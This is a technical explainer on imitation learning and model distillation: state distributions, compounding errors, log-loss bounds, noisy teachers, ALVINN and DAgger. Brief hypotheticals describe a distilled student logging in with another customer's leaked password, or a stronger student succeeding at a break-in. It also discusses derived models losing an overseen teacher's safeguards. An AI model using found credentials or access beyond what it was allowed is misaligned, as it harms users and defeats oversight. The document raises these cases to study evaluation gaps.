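# Imitation and distillation on states the teacher never visited

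## States, policies and what a distillation loss measures

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task from examples of someone or something else performing it. The performer is called the teacher and the program that copies it is called the student; in older papers, they are the "expert" and the "learner". When both are neural networks, training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs is usually called distillation.

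A neural network can learn to steer a car from a human driver. A camera films the road while the person drives, a computer stores each image with the steering direction at that moment, and training adjusts the network until its output for each image roughly matches the driver's steering. A small chat model can likewise learn from a larger one. The developer might send the larger model a hundred thousand prompts, keep the answers, and train the small model to predict them piece by piece. Such distillation is ordinary practice. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes leading AI companies as routinely distilling their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists distillation in the training of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Nemotron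 3 Ultra and several other leading models.

The car and the chat model share a weakness. Training corrects them only in situations that appear in the data, which are mostly ones the teacher got into.

### Policies, states and rollouts

A policy gives a probability for each possible action in each state. A state is everything the policy conditions on when it acts. For the car, the state is the current camera image and the actions are steering directions. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the state is the prompt, all the text so far and anything that software tools have returned. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) argues that the whole context counts because training a model to predict a number after a correct chain of reasoning teaches it something different from training it to predict the same number after an inconsistent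 one.

A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the task, such as one car trip or one finished answer. The horizon, usually written T, is the number of steps in the rollout. A 500-token answer has a horizon of 500, and so does a 20-second drive in which the car picks a steering direction 25 times a second.

Run a policy many times and count how often each state comes up. Those frequencies are the policy's state distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step t when the policy π has chosen every earlier action, and then average over the steps:

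$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses the same definition for language models that carry out long tasks with tools. The subscript π matters because a state distribution belongs to a particular policy run from particular starting states. Changing the policy also changes which states come up.

In behavior cloning, the simplest way to train a student, the developer records states and actions from the teacher's rollouts and fits the student to them by supervised learning. Off-policy distillation trains a student model on text or next-token probabilities from the teacher's rollouts or another fixed dataset. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the rollouts and the teacher scores or relabels each step. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy distillation to learning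 chess by watching a grandmaster, whose superb moves come in positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach who grades each of the novice's own moves.

### The loss as an average over states

Training needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher in a given state. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions agree exactly. For a teacher $\pi_T$ and a student $\pi_S$ in state s, it is

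$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (Swap teacher and student and the answer is 0.51, so the direction matters.)

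The imitation loss averages this disagreement over states:

$$L(\pi_S) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\big[\,D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

D is the KL divergence or some other measure of disagreement, and μ is whichever policy collected the states. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives this common form, plus an optional weight on each state, for methods that match a student's distribution to a teacher's. μ is the teacher in behavior cloning and the student in on-policy distillation, so a developer can switch between the two without changing D.

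A developer who has only the teacher's text, without its probabilities, can still train the student toward the same target. The standard loss is then cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the student's probability for each token the teacher wrote. In the two-token example it is 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is the teacher's own randomness, which no student can remove, and 0.368 is the KL divergence. On the teacher's states, lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount.

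But the developer usually wants the student to agree with the teacher on the states that the student will meet. Ross and colleagues express this goal as finding a policy with low expected loss under $d_\pi$, the policy's own state distribution. They contrast it with the traditional method, which finds a policy with low expected loss under the teacher's distribution. The goal is harder to optimize because $d_\pi$ changes whenever the student does, and in a complicated environment the developer can only learn what $d_\pi$ is like by running the student. A student that errs rarely on the teacher's states can err far more often on the states it reaches itself, and in the worst case the total number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

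### Why a low loss settles nothing about rare states

The distillation loss weights each state by how often the teacher reaches it. If the teacher reaches some state once in a million rollouts and the developer collects 100,000 transcripts, the expected number of appearances is 0.1. There is then about a 90% chance that the dataset doesn't contain the state, in which case the student's behavior there has no effect on the training loss.

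Suppose a customer-service model finds another customer's password in a database result, a state that appears in none of the training transcripts. The teacher would leave the password alone and report the leak. Two students that match the teacher equally well on every transcript could still differ here, with one reporting the leak and the other logging in with the password. Their losses would be equal, so a developer who looks only at the loss has no reason to prefer either.

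A big enough dataset would eventually fix this, but rare states add very little to the loss, even if the developer computes the exact average over the teacher's state distribution, with no sampling error. If answers run to 500 tokens, a state that appears in one rollout in a million has a weight of one in 500 million. If the teacher chooses the safe action there with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.01, the divergence in that state is large, at 4.5 nats. It adds only about nine billionths of a nat to the loss, so a trivial improvement in the student's punctuation would outweigh it.

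The average loss also doesn't account for stakes unless the developer weights it to do so. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, similarly notes that the standard cloning loss gives every token of a response the same weight, whether it belongs to the action the agent carries out or to filler in its reasoning.

An unvisited state is one with zero or negligible probability in the training data. The student's behavior in such states is not random, because the same weights compute its behavior everywhere. Training on common states therefore also changes what the student does in rare ones, quite possibly for the better, but the loss does not measure whether it improved.

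### How a student reaches unvisited states

A student's own errors can lead it to states the teacher never visited. A car that steers a little wrong drifts off center, and its camera then shows a view of the road that the human driver never produced. The network steers less reliably from that view, so the drift gets worse. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls this "feedback-driven covariate shift", where covariate shift means a change in a model's inputs between training and use. A chat model that writes a false step in a proof has the same problem, since it must continue from that step.

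*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured the drift in coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to fix software. Such an agent's state includes the entire history of the run and the current code. The paper converted the states of a cloned student and its teacher into vectors and compared the two sets turn by turn. The distance between them grew as the rollouts went on, while random subsets of the teacher's own rollouts stayed close to one another. This is good evidence that the states differ, but it does not by itself show that the student handled the unfamiliar ones badly.

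Recorded data can sometimes be used to correct this kind of drift. According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, a developer with a simulator can correct for the shift using old demonstrations if the teacher visits every state that the student will, and no state is more than a fixed number of times as likely for the student as for the teacher. If the student visits a state that has zero probability under the teacher, no such bound exists, and the recordings contain no examples of that state to reweight.

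A student can also start in an unfamiliar state without having made a mistake. A car trained in summer may be driven in snow, or a chat model may get a question about a subject that no training prompt covered. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists this as a separate source of deviation, since a finite set of demonstrations may miss part of the task's range. It needs a different remedy, because letting the student drive during training exposes its errors only on the roads used in training.

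Differences in ability can also lead a student to states its teacher never visited. A small model may be unable to do a calculation without writing out the steps, though its teacher does so easily, and so end up partway through a solution in a state the teacher never reaches. Song and Zheng cite work in which a larger teacher produced a weaker student because the gap between them was too wide. A student more capable than its teacher can also reach new states. It might succeed at a break-in where the teacher always failed, and then act with access the teacher never had. More practice on the teacher's transcripts would not prevent this, because the student can get there by being good at the task.

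### ALVINN, the network that learned to drive

Engineers ran into this problem as early as 1989, when Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) described a neural network that steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. This first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct steering, rather than from a human driver. It followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau already anticipated training on a real driver, and warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough because the network would also have to see how to return to the road center after a mistake.

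By 1991, Pomerleau's driving network was learning from a person at the wheel. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* points out that a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. A later chapter, *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, explains why the project rejected the obvious solution of having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have had to switch learning off during each swerve away from the center to keep the network from learning to swerve off the road. Swerving in traffic was also dangerous.

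So the project created the missing states. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of a quarter of a meter, so that one image became fifteen and the data covered positions up to 1.75 meters either side of the driver's. A geometric rule set the steering for each shifted image to the arc that would bring the van back to the point ahead that the driver was aiming for. The fifteen images then replaced fifteen others in a store of 200 recent scenes. Ten of the images dropped were those with the lowest error, which kept a long straight stretch from crowding out the curves. After about five minutes of watching a person drive, the network could steer at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

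A shifted image needs pixels from beyond the edge of the original photograph, and the early method for filling them in smeared the painted road lines sideways. The length of the smear predicted the correct steering well, so the network learned to rely on it and drove poorly on real roads, where there is no smear. Pomerleau compared this method with a more realistic one on 100 test images and found an average steering error of 3.5 output units with the early method and 2.2 with the more realistic one.

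Shifting images did not help with scenes missing from the drive. A network trained on synthetic roads with gentle bends performed poorly at a sharp curve. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reported that a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and that a passing car that appeared later could cause erratic driving. He modeled what such rare scenes look like and added them to the training set. A network trained this way on two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

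These repairs relied on an engineer's ability to calculate the correct steering for a van 1.75 meters off center, which the driver never demonstrated. Language models mostly lack an equivalent calculation. For example, nobody has a formula for what a chat model should write after it has misled a user or found a stranger's password. Engineers can also add only the rare situations they think of.

### The question for overseen models

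Suppose the teacher is an overseen model, meaning that people or trusted systems have checked and corrected its behavior on some set of states. A developer trains a new model, called a derived model, to imitate the teacher but doesn't repeat the checks. A low distillation loss means that the two models agree, on average, over the states in the distillation data. Those states differ from the ones the overseers checked, and in use the derived model will reach some that neither set includes.

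Anthropic accuses three competitors of training on more than 16 million exchanges obtained from Claude without permission, and it expects models made this way to lack Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a stake in this prediction, and its post includes no tests of the derived models. A company that distills its own model is in a better position because it can choose the prompts and repeat the checks. It still has to decide when the teacher's good behavior on the states overseers checked is evidence that the student will behave well on the states it encounters.

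## When small imitation errors compound and when they do not

Suppose a cloned student, tested on recorded teacher rollouts, picks a different action from the teacher in one state out of a thousand. The damage such errors do in use depends largely on what happens after the first one.

### From ε to T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of a cloned student's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. Let every action cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a T-step rollout under the policy π. Let ε be the student's error rate on the teacher's states, averaged over the T steps. Then

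$$J(\pi_S) \le J(\pi_T) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The proof is short if the teacher always takes the same action in the same state. Until its first mistake, the student visits exactly the states that the teacher would have visited. Its chance of making that first mistake at step t is therefore at most its error rate on the teacher's states at step t. Those T error rates add up to Tε, so the chance that the student has made a mistake by any given step is at most Tε. After a mistake, the student may do anything, so its extra cost at each step could be as high as the maximum of 1. Each of the T steps therefore has an expected extra cost of at most Tε, and the total is at most T²ε.

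For a concrete case, take T = 100 and ε = 0.001, and let the cost be the number of mistakes. The student errs with probability 0.001 at each step while it is on course. After its first mistake it never gets back, and every later action is wrong too. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.999^t\big) \approx 4.9$$

If something put the student back on course right after each mistake, the expected number of mistakes would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. With or without recovery, about 90% of rollouts contain no mistakes. The other 10% average about 51 mistakes each when the student can't recover and barely more than one when it can. Over 1,000 steps instead of 100, the expected number of mistakes per rollout is 368 without recovery and 1 with it.

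A student can reach the 100-step task's bound of 10 mistakes if all its errors on the teacher's states come at the first step. Suppose it errs 10% of the time on that step and never on the teacher's later states, so its average error rate is 0.001. If an error on the first step leads to errors on every later step, the student makes 0.1 × 100 = 10 mistakes in expectation. Quadratic growth can also occur in tasks where recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a second mistake can cancel the first, and its formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same T and ε.

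### Recoverability

Most mistakes don't ruin the rest of a task. A car that drifts ten centimeters can steer back, while a car that goes off a bridge can't. Ross and colleagues express the difference as a constant u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Write $Q_t(s,a)$ for the expected cost of taking action a in state s at step t and then letting the teacher finish. The constant must satisfy

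$$Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi_T(s)) \le u$$

for every action, every step and every state that the student can reach at that step. If the teacher gets back to normal within a few steps, u is a small number. If a single mistake can spoil everything that follows, u can be as large as T.

Their bound is

$$J(\pi_S) \le J(\pi_T) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_S$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ is the student's error rate on its own states. To prove it, imagine a series of rollouts with a handover. In rollout k, the student acts for the first k steps and the teacher acts for the rest, so rollout 0 is all teacher and rollout T is all student. Write $J_k$ for the expected cost of rollout k. Then

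$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(J_k-J_{k-1}\big)$$

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Rollouts k and k − 1 are the same up to step k, where one takes the student's action and the other takes the teacher's. The teacher finishes both. Their costs therefore differ only if student and teacher disagree at step k, in a state that the student's own actions led to, and then by at most u. Each term is at most u times the student's error rate at that step, and the T terms together come to at most $uT\varepsilon_S$.

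Behavior cloning doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon_S$, the error rate on the student's own states, because it keeps the error rate low only on the teacher's states. For the student with 4.9 mistakes, the cost is the number of disagreements with the teacher, so u is just 1, because a teacher who takes over makes no further mistakes by definition. The student still does badly because its error rate on its own states is 4.9%, which is 49 times the 0.1% that we would measure on the teacher's rollouts. A small u means that the teacher could recover from a mistake, but the student may never have seen how. DAgger addresses this by having the teacher label the states that the student visits.

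### Log loss and whole rollouts

The usual lesson from these results was that the total error from cloning grows as T² and that a developer needs to query the teacher during training to reduce that growth to T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged this by counting mistakes per rollout instead of per step.

Let $P_S(o)$ and $P_T(o)$ be the probabilities of a complete rollout o under the student and the teacher. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is

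$$D_H^2(P_S,P_T)=\sum_o\Big(\sqrt{P_S(o)}-\sqrt{P_T(o)}\Big)^2$$

It is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no rollout in common. Now let the student choose, from a set Π of candidate policies, the one with the lowest log loss (the cross-entropy that language models usually train on) over n teacher rollouts. If Π contains the teacher, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2(P_S,P_T)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

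Foster and colleagues then use this distance to bound the gap in expected reward between teacher and student. If the teacher is deterministic and the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and R, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most $4R\,D_H^2$. Combining both steps gives a shortfall of at most $8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

The bound does not depend on the rollout length T. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether a rollout has ten steps or ten thousand.

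The dependence on the horizon disappears for two reasons. First, log loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the student gives to the teacher's actions, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Minimizing log loss therefore finds the policy that makes the teacher's complete rollouts most likely, with each rollout as one data point. Second, if the student and teacher are both deterministic and start in the same state with the same randomness in the environment, they visit the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a rollout is therefore the same whether the teacher or the student chooses the actions, so moving from the teacher's states to the student's does not increase it.

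The arithmetic for the student with 4.9 mistakes still holds, but that student goes off course in 9.5% of its rollouts, and the theorem limits how often a well-trained student can do so. The older analysis allowed an error rate of about ln|Π|/n at each step. The new one allows about that much, up to a constant, for the whole rollout, so the per-step rate has to be roughly T times smaller. One mistake still leads to more, but a well-trained student makes the first one less often than the older analysis allowed.

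This relies on several assumptions:

- Some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly, and the class of possible students is not too large for the number of demonstrations.
- Training finds the lowest log loss in that class, or comes close.
- The demonstrations are independent, complete rollouts by the very teacher that the student is supposed to match.
- Rollouts in use begin from the same distribution of starting states as the demonstrations.
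- The total reward of a rollout stays between 0 and R.

The bound can also depend on the horizon T through R and ln|Π|. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = T and the shortfall can grow linearly with T. If the student also has separate weights for every step, ln|Π| grows with T too, and the growth is quadratic again. Language models use the same weights at every step, so they avoid this extra growth. For a teacher that samples its actions, as language models normally do, the bound shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, though it still has no explicit T if R is fixed.

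Foster and colleagues tested the theory with students that had the same architecture as their teachers but new random weights. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the students' shortfall didn't grow as the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow when a small language model had to close longer sequences of brackets. The researchers attribute this to the teacher's policy becoming more complex as the sequences got longer, and a rough measure of the complexity of its weights rose with length. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a longer task can be harder to copy even when errors don't compound.

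Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on their guarantee for deterministic teachers by more than a constant factor across all policy classes, even if it queries the teacher on the student's own states and u = 1. Querying can still help for particular classes. In one of their examples, the teacher makes a complicated random first move and then a simple correction. A student that can query the teacher only has to learn the correction, whereas a cloned student has to learn the complicated move.

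### A student that cannot represent the teacher

A small model often cannot reproduce a large one with any setting of its weights, which violates the first assumption in the list. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error can then grow with the horizon $T$ again. In the paper's bad cases, some available student is within a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ of the teacher, but minimizing log loss selects one at a squared distance of about $T\varepsilon^2$ (up to a constant factor, and until the distance reaches its maximum).

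As a toy example, suppose a deterministic teacher writes 500-token answers and the developer can choose between only two students. Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000, but on the remaining prompt it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.01. Student B gets the first token wrong 18% of the time on every prompt and is otherwise perfect. A's average log loss per answer is 500 × 4.6 / 10,000, or 0.23 nats, and B's is −ln(0.82), or 0.20 nats. A developer who selects by log loss will choose B, even though B goes wrong on 18% of answers and A on only 0.01%. More data won't change the choice, because B's expected loss is lower.

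Rohatgi and colleagues find that a better loss can fix this in principle. An estimator that compares candidate students on the likelihoods of whole rollouts keeps the student's distance from the teacher within a constant factor of the best available, but it requires a search over pairs of policies that is impractical for large models. Any method that trains on a sum of separate per-token losses can be worse than the best student by a factor of order T. This limit also applies to some methods that query the teacher.

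It's unclear how much this barrier matters in practice. In the construction behind it, the best student is at a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$ from the teacher, which is still tiny when multiplied by $T$. The failure of ordinary log loss is more worrying because it doesn't require the mismatch to be so small. Rohatgi and colleagues also list distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student among the likely sources of mismatch.

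### Continuous actions

A steering angle is continuous, so a student will almost never match the teacher's exactly. Two deterministic policies whose angles differ by a thousandth of a degree in every state never produce the same rollout. Their squared Hellinger distance is therefore 2, the maximum, and the log-loss theorem gives no useful guarantee. The developer has to consider how large the errors are and how fast they grow.

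Small imitation errors can grow exponentially, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). If an error grows by 10% per step, one millimeter becomes almost 14 meters after 100 steps. This can happen even when the teacher is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The result applies to every student that is smooth and deterministic, or that adds the same random noise in every state, regardless of the algorithm used to train it on the recordings.

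The proof uses two systems that look alike in the data, each with its own teacher. Each teacher keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other. A student that did nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the teachers poorly. A student that imitates well has to react to what it observes, and whatever reaction it learns will be wrong for at least one of the systems. In that system, its reactions feed its own small errors back into the motion and amplify them.

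Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid this compounding. The student can commit to several actions before observing the state again, which robotics researchers call action chunking. It can sample from a more complicated distribution of actions, as diffusion policies do. Or the teacher's demonstrations can be spread widely enough around the normal path, much like the shifted road images in Pomerleau's driving network. In a 30-step simulation of one of the hard systems, plain cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better and chunking helped further. Applying no control at all gave larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

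These results show that hard systems exist, but an ordinary task may be far easier. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, but its errors didn't grow with the horizon. Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so this argument matters more for robots than for chatbots.

### A noisy teacher

Neither a weak student nor continuous actions can explain why on-policy distillation sometimes beats cloning between language models with the same architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose that the teacher is noisy. The student should match a clean teacher $\pi_T$, but the developer can only query

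$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_T(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

At each step the noisy teacher follows the clean one with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise policy ν. The noise could be typos in human text or the occasional mistakes of a teacher that hasn't finished training.

In a recorded rollout, a slip changes everything that comes after it. The chance that a demonstration reaches step t without a slip is $(1-\eta)^t$, so in a long task there may be hardly any demonstrations of what the clean teacher does near the end. Suppose that the policies are deterministic and that the developer even knows η and ν. To get within a squared Hellinger distance of γ from the clean teacher, cloning needs a number of demonstrations that can be as large as

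$$n\approx(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{\gamma}$$

up to constant factors. (The paper's informal summary prints the other factors inside the exponent, but the formal theorem has only T + 2 there.) Sriraman and colleagues prove that every offline method has exponential growth in the worst case. For T = 100, the factor in front is a harmless 2.8 if η is 0.01, but it is 7.7 billion if η is 0.2. The trouble starts when η rises above roughly 1/T.

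Querying the noisy teacher on the student's rollouts avoids this. The teacher's label may be wrong, but the student's action decides what happens next, so a bad label doesn't spoil the later states. The errors in the labels then average out. The paper's algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), needs about

$$n\approx\frac{T^2\ln|\Pi|}{\gamma^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

rollouts. With η = 0.2, T = 100 and γ = 0.01, that is about 160 million times ln|Π|, compared with 770 billion times ln|Π| for cloning. Both numbers are worst cases and ignore constants, so the growth rates are more informative than the totals. When the developer doesn't know the noise, a related algorithm can still learn from a deterministic teacher, provided that the noise is not too frequent and doesn't concentrate on a few actions. The number of rollouts it needs doesn't depend on T at all.

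The first experiment used a very small transformer that added 31 digits modulo 7 and wrote down the running total after each digit. At every token, the noisy teacher had a 20% chance of writing a random digit. After its first wrong total, it wrote only random digits. By the paper's estimate, 0.29% of the recorded solutions, or roughly 8,800 out of 3 million, had no errors. Cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation failed to learn the task, while both practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as the log-loss theorem suggests.

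Standard on-policy distillation also queries the teacher on the student's states, but this is of little use where the teacher's labels are uninformative. It failed in this experiment because the labels became random as soon as the student's running total was wrong, and sampling the student's tokens at random often caused such errors. NAIL always took the student's most probable token, which kept more of the rollout in states where the teacher's labels were useful.

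The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which started at 9.09% accuracy. The clean teacher sampled at temperature 1 and scored 59.89%. The noisy teacher was the same model sampling at temperature 4, which flattens the token probabilities so much that it often wrote random characters and scored 0%. With the clean teacher, every online method clearly beat cloning, and the best two reached roughly 40%. With the noisy teacher, cloning ended below the student's starting accuracy, and standard on-policy distillation also failed. According to the main text, only one version of NAIL made progress with the noisy teacher, but the appendix reports that both versions passed 9.09%.

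These experiments are better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it is common. Few developers would distill from a teacher that scores 0%. The advantage of online methods with the clean teacher probably has more to do with the student's size, since Sriraman and colleagues think the small model likely can't represent the large one. They also call the noise in the addition task pessimistic, because the teacher can never recover from a slip. A teacher that corrected its errors would give the student useful examples of recovery. In some addition runs with moderate noise or shorter sums, noise helped cloning, and they suggest this may be because the student saw off-course states.

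### The same starting states, and failures rarer than 1 in n

All these theorems assume that rollouts start from the same distribution of states in training and in use. If that distribution changes but no starting state becomes more than C times as common, the student's expected rate of deviating from the teacher can rise by at most a factor of C. But if users bring a kind of prompt that never appeared in training, C is infinite and there is no guarantee, however closely the student matches the teacher on the training prompts.

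Like the distillation loss, the guarantees are averages, so they give little information about rare failures. Suppose a situation comes up in a fraction p of rollouts, and two possible teachers behave differently only there. The chance that n demonstrations all miss the situation is $(1-p)^n$, or about 37% if p = 1/n. When they all miss it, the demonstrations look the same for both teachers, so no training method can determine from them which teacher to copy. This fits Foster and colleagues' lower bound, which shows that every algorithm has a shortfall of order T/n on some task where each step can earn up to 1.

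With 100,000 demonstrations, a situation that arises in 3 of every 100,000 rollouts still has a 5% chance of never appearing. A model that handles a million conversations a day would encounter it about 30 times a day. The proven guarantees are much looser than this. In the earlier example with 10,000 demonstrations, the bound on the shortfall was 0.015, or about 150 times 1/n. High stakes loosen the bound further because it is proportional to R. If a single failure can lose 10,000 times as much as a normal rollout earns, the same guarantee allows an expected loss per rollout of about 150 times a normal rollout's earnings.

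A developer can learn much more about the teacher by choosing the states than by waiting for them to come up. Foster and colleagues construct a task with a state that the teacher never visits, but where the teacher's action would reveal which of two policies it follows. Neither cloning nor DAgger can use that state, because a student that imitates the teacher has no reason to go there. An algorithm that steers to the state and asks the teacher what to do identifies the right policy within a few rollouts. Foster and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but a developer worried about leaked passwords can do something similar by putting a password into a test database and comparing what the teacher and the student do with it.

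## How DAgger trains on the states the student visits

Few tasks have a formula for correcting mistakes like the one Pomerleau used for steering. But the teacher may still know what to do, so a developer can let the student go off course and ask the teacher for the correct action. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in 2011.

### The algorithm

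DAgger starts with an empty dataset and repeats five steps for N rounds:

1. Mix the teacher $\pi_T$ with the current student $\hat\pi_i$ to get the policy that will act in round i, $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi_T + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the student does.
2. Run this mixture for several rollouts and record every state it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would take there.
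4. Add the new examples to those from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next student on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

At the end, the developer tests the students from all the rounds and keeps the best one.

If the student steers left where the teacher would steer right, the car goes left, and the next camera image results from that mistake. The label for the earlier image is still "right". The student's actions affect which states enter the dataset but never serve as labels.

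In the first round there is no trained student yet, so Ross and colleagues typically set $\beta_1 = 1$. The teacher then chooses every action, and the round amounts to behavior cloning. After that, the developer can lower β gradually, for example by halving it each round. Early students make mistakes that later ones won't, and a few teacher actions keep the rollouts from filling up with states that soon become irrelevant. The simplest version sets β to zero from the second round on, so there is no schedule to tune and every later rollout contains the states the student reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues found that this version often works best in practice.

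### Why the rounds lead somewhere

Each new student might visit new states and do badly in them, so this process might never settle down. Ross and colleagues ruled this out with a result from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a series of choices and finds out after each one how good it was.

In each round, the learner chooses a policy before seeing that round's loss function. Its regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. A no-regret algorithm's regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, N, grows, even if an adversary picks the loss functions. One way to achieve this is to choose, in each round, the policy with the lowest total loss so far. If the losses are strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), this strategy's regret falls roughly as 1/N.

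DAgger follows that strategy when it trains on all the earlier data. Take the loss in round i to be the disagreement with the teacher on the states from that round:

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

If the student acts alone, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is its loss on its own states, which is the quantity that the developer wants to reduce. Leaving aside the first round, where the teacher acts, the definition of regret gives

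$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N,\qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

where $\gamma_N$ is the regret and Π is the set of policies the student can learn. The best of the N students is at least as good as their average, so at least one of them has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on its own states. With the recoverability constant u from the previous section, its total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, once the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT. Cloning's worst case, by contrast, grows with T².

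The proof also allows the teacher to keep acting, provided that the average of β over the rounds goes to zero. This requires extra rounds, because even a small β means that the teacher will probably act at least once in a long rollout and change the states that follow. In a 100-step task, the extra term in the bound is the largest possible loss multiplied by 2/N for the simplest version, about 17/N if β halves each round, and about 107/N if β falls by a tenth each round. After 20 rounds, only the simplest version's term is small enough to be useful, though these are worst cases and halving β can work well.

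The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error any available student can achieve when copying the teacher on the collected states. It is zero if some student matches the teacher in all of them. With T = 100 and u = 5, if even the best student disagrees with the teacher in 2% of those states, the bound allows an extra cost of about 10 per rollout, and more rounds won't remove it. A developer can't know $\varepsilon_N$ in advance because it depends on which states the successive students visit.

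The proof doesn't carry over directly to neural networks because their loss isn't convex in the weights, so the argument is mainly a guide.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floated in space, so a badly steered kart fell off. The game put it back in the middle of the track. A person supplied the correct steering. The student was a linear function of the colors in a shrunken 25 × 19 image, and it chose a direction five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

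Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. DAgger's student almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The student trained with SMILe, an earlier algorithm that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. SMILe also trains a new policy in each round, but it adds that policy to a random mixture instead of replacing the old one, so the final controller sometimes uses a bad policy from the mixture.

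In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The student received only a grid of features around Mario and chose which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples, and the score was the average distance Mario covered on stages about 4,250 units long.

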